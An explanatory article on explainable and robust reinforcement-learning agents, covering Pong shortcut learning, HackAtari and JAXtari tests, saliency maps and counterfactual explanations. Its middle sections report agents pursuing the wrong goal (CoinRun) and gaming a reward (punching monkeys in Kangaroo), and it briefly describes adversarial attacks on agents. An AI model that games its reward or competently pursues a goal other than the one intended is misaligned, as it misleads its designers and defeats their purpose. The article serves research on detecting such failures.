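# Explainable and robust reinforcement-learning agents

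## What it means for a reinforcement-learning agent to be explainable or robust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible in an environment. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards whatever earned more, without being shown the right actions. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, energy systems, trading and the tuning of large language models. An agent is explainable to the extent that people can understand why it acts as it does, and robust to the extent that it keeps performing well when something about its situation changes. Both terms are loose because they don't specify which behaviour needs explaining, to whom, or which change the agent has to withstand.

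### States, rewards and policies

The Atari table-tennis game Pong illustrates the states, actions, dynamics and reward that make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. Two paddles slide up and down at opposite edges of the screen and bat a ball between them. The state s at each time step consists of the positions and velocities of the ball and both paddles. The agent picks an action a (up, down or stay), and the game moves to a new state according to its dynamics, a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′. The game also returns a reward r, which is +1 if the opponent has just missed the ball, −1 if the agent has, and 0 otherwise. Play stops when one side has 21 points, so the final score, which is the sum of the rewards, ranges from −21 to +21. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only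 on the current state and action.

An agent often has no access to the state and receives only an observation of it. In Pong, the observation is the pixels on the screen, and a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a version of the model that keeps states and observations separate. This distinction matters for robustness because a smudge on the screen changes what the agent sees without moving the ball.

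The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode (here, one game), usually with later rewards counting for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

maximise over π: J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

E stands for the average over all the games that π might play, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won 100 steps from now adds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, to the return. The formula counts only rewards, so a policy that wins by watching the ball and one that wins by using some other cue get the same J if they win equally often.

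Two training algorithms appear often in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate, for each available action, the return from taking it and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy network directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more probable while keeping each adjustment small.

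The trained agent is a neural network, which is hard to interpret even though every number in it can be inspected. In a ball-and-paddle video game, for example, the network turns pixels into a score for each action through layers of weighted sums, and no single weight stands for "ball" or "paddle". Following each parameter through the whole network is intractable (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*), so even experts cannot tell which features the network uses or how it uses them.

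### Robust to what?

*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review of the field, defines robustness as "the ability to cope with variations or uncertainty of one's environment", and adds that researchers always pursue it with respect to specific uncertainties. A claim of robustness with no change named is therefore close to empty. Four kinds of change cover most of the work:

- **Observations.** What reaches the agent differs from what is there. Someone dims the Pong screen, or a sensor adds noise. The true state and the dynamics stay as they were, as *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) points out.
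- **Dynamics.** The same action in the same state leads somewhere else. The ball picks up speed, or the paddle responds late. An agent that trained in simulation meets this kind of change on a real machine, a problem that roboticists call the reality gap.
- **Task.** The objects, the layout or the goal differ from those in training. A designer might hide one of the paddles, or stop it from moving.
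- **Opponent.** Another player behaves in a way that the agent never met in training. Formally the opponent is part of the dynamics, but an opponent can pick its moves to exploit the agent's weak spots, which wind and friction cannot.

The boundaries between types of disturbance are a matter of convention. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, treats faults that alter an action after the agent chooses it but before it is carried out as a separate type. These faults could equally well be classed as changes in dynamics, since from the agent's side, a paddle that sometimes fails to move up when commanded simply moves differently.

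An agent's robustness also depends on how the disturbance arises. Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of agents in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Returns fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when it was present only at test time rather than also in training. In Ant, another simulated walker, the same group let a language model choose the disturbances to a PPO agent's observations, within a range of 0.2 to 0.8. These did more damage than random noise from the same range. An agent that passes a test with random noise can therefore still fail when the disturbances are chosen deliberately. Much robust training prepares agents for deliberate disturbances by optimising for the worst change within a stated limit.

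### One kind without another

An agent that is robust to one kind of disturbance is not necessarily robust to others. For continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the torque on a joint, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) reports that all the agents tested handled disturbances to their actions fairly well but did worse with disturbances to the dynamics or to their observations. In these tests, methods designed for robustness had no consistent, substantial advantage over ordinary ones.

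The divide can also run inside a single kind. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, took Atari agents and altered the screen image in simple ways: a blur, a slight rotation, a shift by a pixel, a change of brightness and contrast. Some of the agents had ordinary DQN-style training. Others came from SA-DDQN and RADIAL, two methods that train an agent to resist any small change to its pixels up to a fixed size. Korkmaz measured the damage as

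impact = (score without the change − score with it) / (score without the change − lowest possible score)

so that 0 means no harm and 1 means total collapse. These are the results in BankHeist, a game of robbing banks and dodging police cars, averaged over ten runs:

| Change to the image | Ordinary training | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
| Rotation by 1.4 degrees | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 |
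| Shift by one pixel each way | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |

The SA-DDQN agent was barely affected by a blur that made the other two agents fail, but it failed completely when the observation was rotated by 1.4 degrees. Both disturbances are faint to a human eye. In Pong, the ordinary agent scored −21.0 under blur, losing every point.

Korkmaz draws a stronger conclusion, that training against small pixel changes can leave an agent worse off than no such training. A separate test that varied the strength of each change supports this. Over a range of mild brightness shifts, the specially trained agent's performance collapsed, with an impact close to 1, while the ordinary agent was almost unaffected. The table cannot support the conclusion, because Korkmaz reused settings that had already severely impaired the ordinary agents in an earlier test.

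Training an agent against one kind of disturbance does, however, sometimes protect it against another. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), agents trained against attacks on their observations also earned higher returns when the experimenters changed physical parameters of the simulation, in tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Those tasks usually give the agent a few physical measurements instead of an image, which may be part of the reason, though neither paper tests this. It is safer to measure each kind of robustness separately.

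### What counts as an explanation

Explainability is less settled, and Qing and colleagues found no standard definition of it in the field. Some researchers define it as how well a person can understand a decision, others as how consistently a person can predict what the model will do. An agent can meet the second definition without meeting the first, since a person may learn to predict a paddle's movements without any idea of what drives them.

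An explanation can come from the policy itself or from a separate method. A policy is interpretable by design if a person can read its decision procedure. "If the ball is above the paddle, go up; if it is below, go down" is such a policy for Pong, and a small decision tree is a longer set of such rules. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained policy that a separate method produces. The best-known example is the saliency map, which marks the parts of the screen to which the network's output is most sensitive. A decision tree trained to imitate a neural network, a procedure known as distillation, can serve either purpose. If the tree then plays the game, the policy in use is readable. If the network keeps playing and the tree only describes it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may describe the network incorrectly.

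Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or a whole policy. A local explanation answers a question such as "Why did the paddle go up just now?", and a global one answers "How does this agent play?" Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a seminar held in September 2024, say that an explanation can be local in two ways, by covering few states or by covering a short stretch of time. An account of one rally covers few states but a fairly long stretch of time. The choice of scope affects how useful an explanation is in practice. According to the report, many existing methods either explain isolated actions or summarise entire policies at too high a level to be useful.

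### Faithful and convincing

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determines the agent's action. For example, "the paddle went up because the ball was heading for the top corner" is plausible and is how a human player would explain the move, but it is unfaithful if the network in fact follows the opponent's paddle. Viewers' agreement can't establish whether the explanation is faithful, but an intervention might, such as moving only the ball in the image and checking whether the action changes.

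An explanation can match an agent's behaviour without showing how the agent chooses its actions. A decision tree may pick the same action as the agent's network in nearly every state of ordinary play, yet rely on different information. In Pong, for example, a tree that relies on the ball's position will match a network that relies on the opponent's paddle as long as the ball and paddle move together. The mismatch appears only when they separate.

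A group at the seminar warned that people, too, may justify a choice well when asked, even though the choice does not match the justification. The reinforcement-learning participants therefore listed faithfulness among the measures that can be checked computationally, and put users' trust and mental models under a separate, human-centred heading. Human judgement is also limited because the agent may play the game better than the people judging its explanations. In a celebrated match, the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a 37th move that observers first took for a mistake and only later considered brilliant. A faithful explanation of that move could well have seemed poor to them at the time.

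### What a sequence of decisions adds

Most methods for explaining neural networks were developed for classifiers, which take one input and return one label. Agents differ from classifiers in two ways that make them harder to explain.

A reinforcement-learning agent's actions have delayed consequences. A Pong agent may lose a point because it drifted out of position forty steps earlier, and an explanation of the last frame will miss that error. The credit-assignment problem is to work out which earlier actions led to a later reward, and both training and explanation have to deal with it in some way. Baier and colleagues suggest that explanations should look backwards, to the events that led to a state, and forwards, to what is likely to follow from an action. "Up, because otherwise the ball gets past in a dozen steps" is a forward-looking reason, which a map of important pixels cannot express.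 Each action also shapes the states that come next. One odd move can take the agent into positions it never encountered in training, where it may no longer play well and earlier explanations of its behaviour may not apply.

The other difficulty is identifying an agent's goal. The designer supplies a reward rather than the correct labels a classifier is given, and the network contains no separate statement of the agent's goal. Observers have to infer the goal from behaviour, and several may fit, such as winning points, staying level with the ball, or copying the other paddle. People at the seminar also disagreed about what a goal is. Some were willing to represent it as a reward function, while others held that goals are usually symbolic descriptions of classes of states, such as "the ball is past the opponent".

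### Two separate literatures

Work on robustness came out of engineering. The 2022 review traces it to robust optimisation, game theory and, above all, robust control, which from the 1980s designed controllers to remain stable under the worst disturbance the designer allowed for. Morimoto and Doya brought the idea into reinforcement learning with a method that "explicitly takes into account input disturbance as well as modeling errors", as quoted in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and Iyengar's robust dynamic programming followed in 2005. A second wave began in 2017, when researchers showed that the tiny image changes known to fool classifiers also fool DQN agents. That year, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* proposed treating simulator errors as extra forces, which a second agent learns to apply where they do the most harm. Explainable reinforcement learning descends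 mainly from the study of image and text classifiers, and many of its surveys adopted the classifier vocabulary of local, global, intrinsic and post-hoc. According to Saulières, who could draw on twelve earlier surveys, the field still had no agreed taxonomy in 2025. Baier and colleagues describe early attempts at explainability in planning, reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems that developed their terms in isolation from one another.

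Research on explainability and robustness sometimes uses the same tool for different purposes. Schott and colleagues list distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one, as a defence. The small network learns smoother boundaries between actions, so a slight disturbance is less likely to change which action it chooses, although strong attacks still succeed. Saulières lists the technique as a way to turn an opaque policy into a tree that a person can read.

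## Why the two aims are pursued together

The case for pursuing explainability and robustness together starts from the fact that an agent's return depends only on its rewards, whatever its reasons for acting. A wrong reason doesn't reduce the return while training conditions hold, because training would have pushed the agent away from it if it did. The harm appears when conditions change and the cue the agent relies on no longer goes with the right action.

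Predicting whether an agent will perform well when conditions change requires both an explanation of what it responds to and tests under changed conditions. Without tests, the explanation may misrepresent the agent's behavior. Tests can't cover every possible change, and a drop in the score doesn't show what caused it.

A simplified version of Pong shows why reward cannot separate a right reason from a wrong one. Let b be the height at which the ball reaches the agent's side, e the height of the opponent's paddle at that moment, and w half the length of the agent's own paddle. A policy that moves to b always returns the ball. A policy that moves to e returns it whenever

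|b − e| ≤ w

If the opponent follows the ball closely, this condition holds in nearly every exchange and the two policies earn the same return. Which policy the network learns therefore depends on something other than reward, such as which object is easier to detect on the screen.

### The Pong shortcut

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) developed SCoBots, agents that choose actions with a decision tree over named quantities such as the distance between two objects. When the researchers read the tree's decision for one moment of a Pong game, they saw that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

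The reason is that the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball's vertical position with a small delay. The correlation between the two positions is above 0.99, so the opponent's height accounts for at least 98% of the variation in the ball's height. The ball also flickers on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this made the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue. By their account, nobody had noticed the problem before, even though Pong is among the oldest and most familiar test games in the field.

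They then tested ordinary agents that learn from pixels. These were convolutional networks that received the last four frames in black and white and trained with PPO for 20 million frames. The agents scored well, and their saliency maps marked the ball and both paddles as relevant, so a viewer could reasonably believe that the agents were tracking the ball.

The test used two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, called LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball. With the opponent hidden, both the pixel agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of a player that moves at random, even though the ball and the agent's own paddle were still visible. Agents trained with DQN dropped similarly.

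Hiding the opponent in Pong may make it harder to know where to aim, but an agent can still play well. Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots with the opponent removed from the list of objects, and these agents could play both the original game and the version with the hidden opponent by returning steep, near-vertical shots that the opponent struggles to catch. The agents that failed when the opponent was hidden therefore had enough visible information to play well but had not learned to use it.

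The lazy opponent is a cleaner test in one respect, because nothing disappears from the screen. When the opponent strikes the ball, e stays fixed at that height while the ball travels on, so the gap between b and e can grow well beyond w. TU Darmstadt's research page *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* reports that pixel agents lose score here too and choose actions that make no sense to an observer. Its conclusion is "Heatmaps are not enough". A heatmap, or saliency map, can show that the ball matters to the network without showing what the network uses it for.

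### An earlier case: CoinRun

The best-known precedent is an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (di Langosco et al., 2022). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a figure runs, jumps over obstacles and dodges monsters to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent meets many different layouts. During training the coin was always at the far right end, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents tended to run past it to the end of the level, still clearing the obstacles with skill.

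Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in every training level. The agents learned to get to the end, and their training scores could not have revealed which goal they had learned. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, after training in which that goal coincided with the right one.

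The variety of levels did not help, because varied training protects an agent only against the kinds of change it includes, and these levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position. The failure became less common when di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels.

The CoinRun agent keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal, while the Pong agent loses its skill when it loses its cue. This difference matters for safety because an agent that plays badly is easy to notice, whereas one that competently does the wrong thing may look fine for some time. The Pong agent's score alone doesn't show whether it had the wrong goal (staying level with the other paddle) or the right goal and poor evidence about where the ball was. Delfosse and colleagues class Pong as goal misalignment, meaning that an agent optimises a side-goal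 that matches the intended goal in training but not afterwards. That label fits the decision tree, whose rule explicitly compares the paddles, but it is an inference for the pixel agents.

Some failures occur even when conditions do not change. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points in total than the rescue, so agents tend to stay there punching and get high scores without finishing the level. The reward is at fault, and a robustness test would not reveal the problem because the agent behaves the same unwanted way in training and in use. To find it, someone has to compare what the agent is doing with the purpose of the game.

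### Easier games, lower scores

Pong could be an exception. To find out how common such shortcuts are, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, simplified many Atari games and ran trained agents on them without retraining. Most robustness tests make a task harder, which makes a lower score difficult to interpret because people also do worse when a game speeds up or fills with enemies, whereas added difficulty cannot explain a score that collapses on an easier game.

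The tool HackAtari edits a game while it runs. The standard benchmark, the Arcade Learning Environment, runs the original game programs in an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The console had only 128 bytes of working memory, where a game stores values such as positions, speeds and counters. HackAtari overwrites some of these values. It can stop the monkeys in Kangaroo from appearing, for example, but it cannot move the ladders, because their positions are not in that memory. Most of its edits therefore cancel something the game would otherwise do.

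Delfosse and Blüml highlight two of the failures in their summary. Agents trained to cross a busy road fail when the cars are stopped, and agents trained on Pong fail to catch the ball when the opponent is easier to beat. A person who can cross through traffic would find it very easy to cross when the cars are stopped.

The experiments covered several training algorithms and network designs and compared them with human players on 15 games. IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game running in parallel, lost more than 50% of its performance on 10 of the 15 games, while the human players showed no such drop. SCoBots with decision trees lost only about 20% overall, but other agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels also did poorly on the simplified games.

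Delfosse and colleagues report the number of participants as both 128 and 134, and the number of game variations as both 30 and 32. The second figure for variations is probably correct, since an appendix lists 32 over 17 games. They had issued no revised version by January 2026. Neither discrepancy could overturn drops of this size, but the work is a preprint shown at two workshops, and its exact figures warrant some caution.

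The comparison with humans is also less even than the title suggests, because people already know that a parked car is less dangerous than a moving one. An agent trained from scratch on a single game has seen only moving cars and has had no reward from which to learn what a stationary one means. The result shows that such training does not produce common sense about roads, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that bring knowledge from elsewhere, such as language models that play games.

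The SCoBots' smaller loss does not establish that readable agents are more robust, because the SCoBots also differ from IMPALA in other ways. They receive objects rather than pixels, they compute relations between objects explicitly, and a person may have removed misleading objects beforehand. To isolate the effect of readability, a comparison would have to hold these differences fixed and vary only whether a tree or a network makes the final decision.

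### A rebuilt Atari

In a successor, *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. Because they wrote the game logic themselves, they can change parts that memory edits never reached. In Kangaroo, they can move the ladders, replace the characters' pictures, or deduct points for punching.

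PPO agents were trained on the unaltered versions of 15 games, from Pong and Breakout to the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, and then run on altered versions with no further training. Their scores fell under most of the modifications and rarely improved. On several games, scores fell even when the change only simplified the game or replaced the pictures of objects without affecting play. Agents also found the same shortcuts in the rebuilt versions of Kangaroo and BankHeist as in the originals.

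The new results broaden the old ones but are not an independent replication, because JAXtari comes from the same Darmstadt group and three of its eight authors had also worked on HackAtari. Delfosse and colleagues do cite related findings from other researchers, going back to Farebrother and colleagues in 2018. The averages come from three training runs per game. Some of the games are also poor tests for a drop in scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, ordinary algorithms hardly learn to score, so their scores can't fall much.

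They report both the signed change in score and its absolute size, and they take an absolute size that stays well above zero as a sign of consistent collapse. But the absolute size increases with gains and random variation as well as with losses. The signed change, which is negative in most cases, is the better evidence.

### Shortcut or unfamiliar screen?

An agent's performance may drop sharply on an easier version of a game either because the agent relied on a cue that the change removed or because the screen looks different from anything the network has processed. In the second case, the network's output can go wrong even if the agent had relied on the right cues.

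An unfamiliar screen may be enough to make an agent fail. Korkmaz's Atari agents, trained in the ordinary way, collapsed in BankHeist when the picture shifted by one pixel in each direction, which removed no important cue. JAXtari also suggests this. It aims to keep the rules and learning challenge of the original games, but according to the paper, small differences in implementation prevent a trained agent from moving directly between independently written simulators. If a faithful copy of a game can make an agent fail, a drop in performance on a simplified version is not strong evidence of shortcuts by itself.

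This objection is weaker against the Pong evidence than against the rest, mainly because of the SCoBots. They work from a list of objects, so strange pixels cannot explain their failure, and the tree shows the rule they used. SCoBots that never had access to the opponent's position could still play when the opponent was hidden. This is close to a controlled experiment, although a missing opponent also makes the list of objects unusual. For the pixel agents, the case rests on the similarity between their failure and that of the SCoBots, which is suggestive. Most of the HackAtari and JAXtari results lack a comparable analysis of the agent's rule.

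A sharper test would compare two equally unfamiliar changes. One change would repaint the opponent's paddle in a colour the agent has never seen but let it move as usual. The other would keep the paddle's normal colour but hold it still. An agent that relies on the paddle's movement should perform worse with the still paddle than with the repainted one, whereas an agent that is disrupted by anything unfamiliar should do badly with the repainted paddle too.

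Another difficulty is that a modification can change what counts as playing well. If punching a monkey now loses points, an agent that keeps punching is doing what its training rewarded, and even a full understanding of the original game would not have given it a reason to stop. By contrast, an agent that can no longer catch the ball because its opponent stands still has plainly missed something about Pong. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and recommend that researchers report visual changes, dynamics changes, reward changes, simplifications and harder variants separately.

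All of this evidence comes from Atari games. They are useful for this research because they have known rules and few objects, and a simplification is easy to recognise. Professional developers made them for human players, so researchers did not design the tasks around their own hypotheses. But events in an old console game repeat far more exactly than events on a street or in a power station. The opponent tracks the ball almost perfectly because of that regularity, and shortcuts in other settings may be weaker or just harder to find.

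### Who expects explanations to help

Researchers at TU Darmstadt, where the Pong, HackAtari and JAXtari work originated, hold most strongly that explainability serves robustness. Saliency maps had missed the problem behind the Pong failure, so Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the field needs "inherently transparent RL models". Raban Emunds, a doctoral student in the group and one of JAXtari's developers, describes his research as making reinforcement-learning agents more interpretable and more robust to changes in the environment.

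*Improving the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an undated project plan from the University of Liverpool, describes a similar programme. The researcher calls interpretability the key to checking that an algorithm "acts the way it acts for the right reasons". The researcher plans to attack agents, use interpretability techniques to find out what the attacks reveal, and then look for defences. This last stage relies on the expectation that better understanding "should provide ways to make it more robust", but the plan reports no results.

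Schott and colleagues, who specialize in robustness, state the link most firmly, writing that explainable reinforcement learning "enhances robustness by making agents' decision-making processes transparent". They expect transparency to make errors easier to detect and correct, and to help people intervene against attacks. But they give the subject only one paragraph of a long survey, and that paragraph includes no experiment in which an explanation raised a robustness score. They also note that a more interpretable model may perform worse in a complex environment.

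European law gives developers a more practical reason to pursue both aims. The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee them be able to understand their capacities and limitations, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These rules do not cover an agent that plays Pong, but they might cover one that manages part of an electricity grid. If they did, its developer would have to make it both explainable and robust, whether or not one quality helps to produce the other.

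These duties do not yet apply because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

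### Does understanding an agent make it robust?

In the Pong experiments, explainability alone did not make the agents robust. The first SCoBots were readable from the list of objects to the chosen action, but they still dropped to random play when the opponent vanished. They became robust to that change after the experimenters used the explanation to identify the problem, removed the opponent from the agent's input and trained again. The general claim that explainability "enhances robustness" is therefore too strong, unless it includes the person who reads the explanation and acts on it.

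Researchers can also make an agent robust without explaining its behavior. Moving the coin around in some of the training levels makes CoinRun agents more reliable, whether or not anyone has looked inside the network. Delfosse and colleagues propose applying the same idea on a larger scale by randomly changing a game's appearance and dynamics throughout training.

Without explanations, testers have to decide for themselves what to vary. CoinRun's designers varied the layout of the levels but not the coin's position. In Pong, few people would have thought to test an opponent that stands still, because that seems to make the game easier for the agent, but the decision tree showed that the test was worth running. Explanations are therefore most useful when there are many possible changes and each test takes a lot of resources.

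Faster tests somewhat weaken the argument for pursuing the two aims together. On a single GPU, a PPO agent can train on 100 million steps of a JAXtari game in under an hour from pixels, or in less than seventeen minutes from lists of objects. At that speed, a researcher can try many modifications and see which ones lower the agent's performance. This approach suits simulated games, but on a physical robot each failed test takes time and may break something, so knowing where to look is more useful.

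Explanations also need to be tested. In the Atari game Skiing, a SCoBot steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally, and Delfosse and colleagues conclude that it does the right thing for the right reason. They are probably correct, since the game is about the position of the flags. But the saliency maps of the pixel agents in Pong also looked sensible until someone altered the opponent, and the only games altered in that study were versions of Pong, so the Skiing explanation was not tested in this way.

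Explainability also depends on robustness. A counterfactual explanation describes what the agent would have done if something had been different, such as "the paddle would have stayed put if the ball had been lower". Schott and colleagues point to work by Avery and colleagues (2022) on interventional robustness, which such explanations need to be reliable. If an agent reacts erratically to small changes, a person who relies on a true statement about one altered situation will predict the agent's behaviour badly in the next.

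Finally, understanding an agent can also help an opponent attack it. Schott and colleagues describe work by Jiang and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to identify when forcing a bad action on an agent does the most damage. A simpler attack is possible in Pong, where a player who knows that the agent is following their paddle can return the ball and then stand still.

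## Explaining a trained agent after the fact

Post-hoc methods differ in how much access they need to the trained agent. Some only need to show it a state and record its action. Others need the numbers that the network computes on the way to an action, or a second network that someone has to train. Four kinds of method cover much of the work on single decisions:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
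|---|---|---|
| Perturbation saliency map | A screen image, and the network's outputs before and after each small blur | A picture marking the regions where blurring changed the outputs most |
| Counterfactual explanation | A state and the action the agent chose there | A similar state in which the agent acts differently |
| Shapley values | A state split into features, and the agent's outputs when some features are missing | A share of the credit for each feature |
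| Future-reward account | A state, and a network that predicts rewards step by step | The reward the agent expects at each coming step |

### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a widely used saliency map for game-playing agents. Their program blurs a small patch of the current frame and passes the result through the network, which produces one number per action. A higher number makes that action more probable. The score for the patch is

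S = ½ ‖u − u′‖²

where u is the list of outputs for the original frame, u′ is the list for the blurred one, and ‖u − u′‖² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose an agent can only go up or down and its outputs are (2, 0). Blurring the ball turns them into (1, 1). Each output has changed by 1, the squares add up to 2, and the score is 1. In terms of behaviour, the agent has gone from choosing "up" 88% of the time to choosing it half the time. Repeating this across the screen gives the map. Greydanus and colleagues blur the patch because covering it with a grey square would add a new edge and colour, to which the network might also react.

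The score does not measure the direction of the change. If the blur had produced (3, −1), the score would still be 1, although the agent would be more likely to go up. Outputs of (3, 1) would also give a score of 1, but the agent's behaviour would not change, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two outputs. A bright patch can therefore mark something with no influence on the action. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw outputs because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did.

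The maps are also easy to overinterpret. Greydanus and colleagues had a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent and was not robust. That may be right, but the blur affected only the current frame, and the agent remembered information from earlier frames. It could have been following the ball from memory.

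A better test used agents with a shortcut that the experimenters had planted. Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert agent and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely move. Control networks saw random values in the same place. Both kinds reached human-level scores, and the experimenters could not tell them apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. So a map can expose a shortcut, at least when the shortcut has its own place on the screen and obviously does not belong in the game. The opponent's paddle in Pong is part of the game, so a map that highlights it does not look suspicious.

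### Testing what people read into the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Many were also hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

They then tested three claims of their own on agents trained with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can edit the game's state, such as the positions of objects. A blur, by contrast, changes only the picture and may produce a frame that could never appear in play.

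The first claim came from Breakout, where the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks. Good agents tend to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces behind it, and the tunnel lights up on the map, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. If it does, the bright patch should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the patch grew brighter in one direction and fainter in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness had depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

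The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using the score to tell where it was in the game. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each alteration changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but hardly changed the score's brightness on the map. The correlation between changes in reward and saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it showed almost nothing about which alterations would harm the agent's performance.

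The last test found little support for the impression that enemies grew brighter as they came closer, which had suggested that the agent was monitoring nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, the relation between distance and brightness was weak, and it was positive for some enemies and negative for others. Moving the enemies nearer or further away had no detectable effect on their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, which covers one training algorithm and two games. The Breakout test also assumes that an agent that understands tunnels would be equally sensitive to a tunnel anywhere on the screen, but even a good player might depend on the tunnel more in some positions than in others. The result is evidence against the general claim that people had drawn from the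 map, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong about the frame it came from.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) points out that these maps also depend on parameters, such as the size of the blur, and proposes a procedure for tuning those parameters before comparing methods.

### The nearest state with a different action

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a state that makes the agent choose a different action. For an agent that works from pixels, the hard part is producing an altered screen that still looks like the game. The smallest change to the pixels is often a faint pattern that changes the network's choice but doesn't help a person understand why.

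Researchers therefore train a second, generative network to draw the altered screen. In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), people who had just played Space Invaders for five minutes rated the realism of such images on a six-point scale. The generated images averaged 4.00, real frames 4.97, and images from a simplified version of the method 1.93. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) treats the problem as translation between two sets of images, such as screens where the agent goes left and screens where it goes right. The generator learns to turn an image from the first set into a plausible member of the second.

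A counterfactual state may be useless as advice if the agent could not have reached it. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, give the example of a crashed self-driving car. A counterfactual state may show that the car would have been safe in the left lane, even though another vehicle was blocking the way there. ACTER instead searches for a different sequence of actions. It takes the last few actions before a failure, makes many slightly altered copies, and mixes and mutates them over several generations. It keeps only sequences that avoid the failure, and favours those that change few actions, change them late, and still work when other things in the simulation turn out differently.

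Gajcin and Dusparic tried this on a DQN agent that crashed in 247 of 1,000 drives on a simulated motorway. ACTER found an alternative sequence of actions for 89% of the crashes, against 53% for the best of five simpler methods. Its alternatives avoided the crash in about 85% of cases when the other cars behaved differently. In a second environment, where the agent grows a tomato plant, ACTER found an alternative for all 62 failures. However, every method scores 0.0 there in the results table for holding up under different weather, although Gajcin and Dusparic claim in the text that ACTER did best in both environments. Such a sequence also explains the crash more than the agent, because it shows actions that would have avoided the crash but that the agent's network might never have chosen.

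### Would a twin agent do the same?

A counterfactual explanation describes one trained network. An agent retrained with the same algorithm and settings will make different exploratory moves and see its data in a different order, so it may score just as well but react differently to the same change of state.

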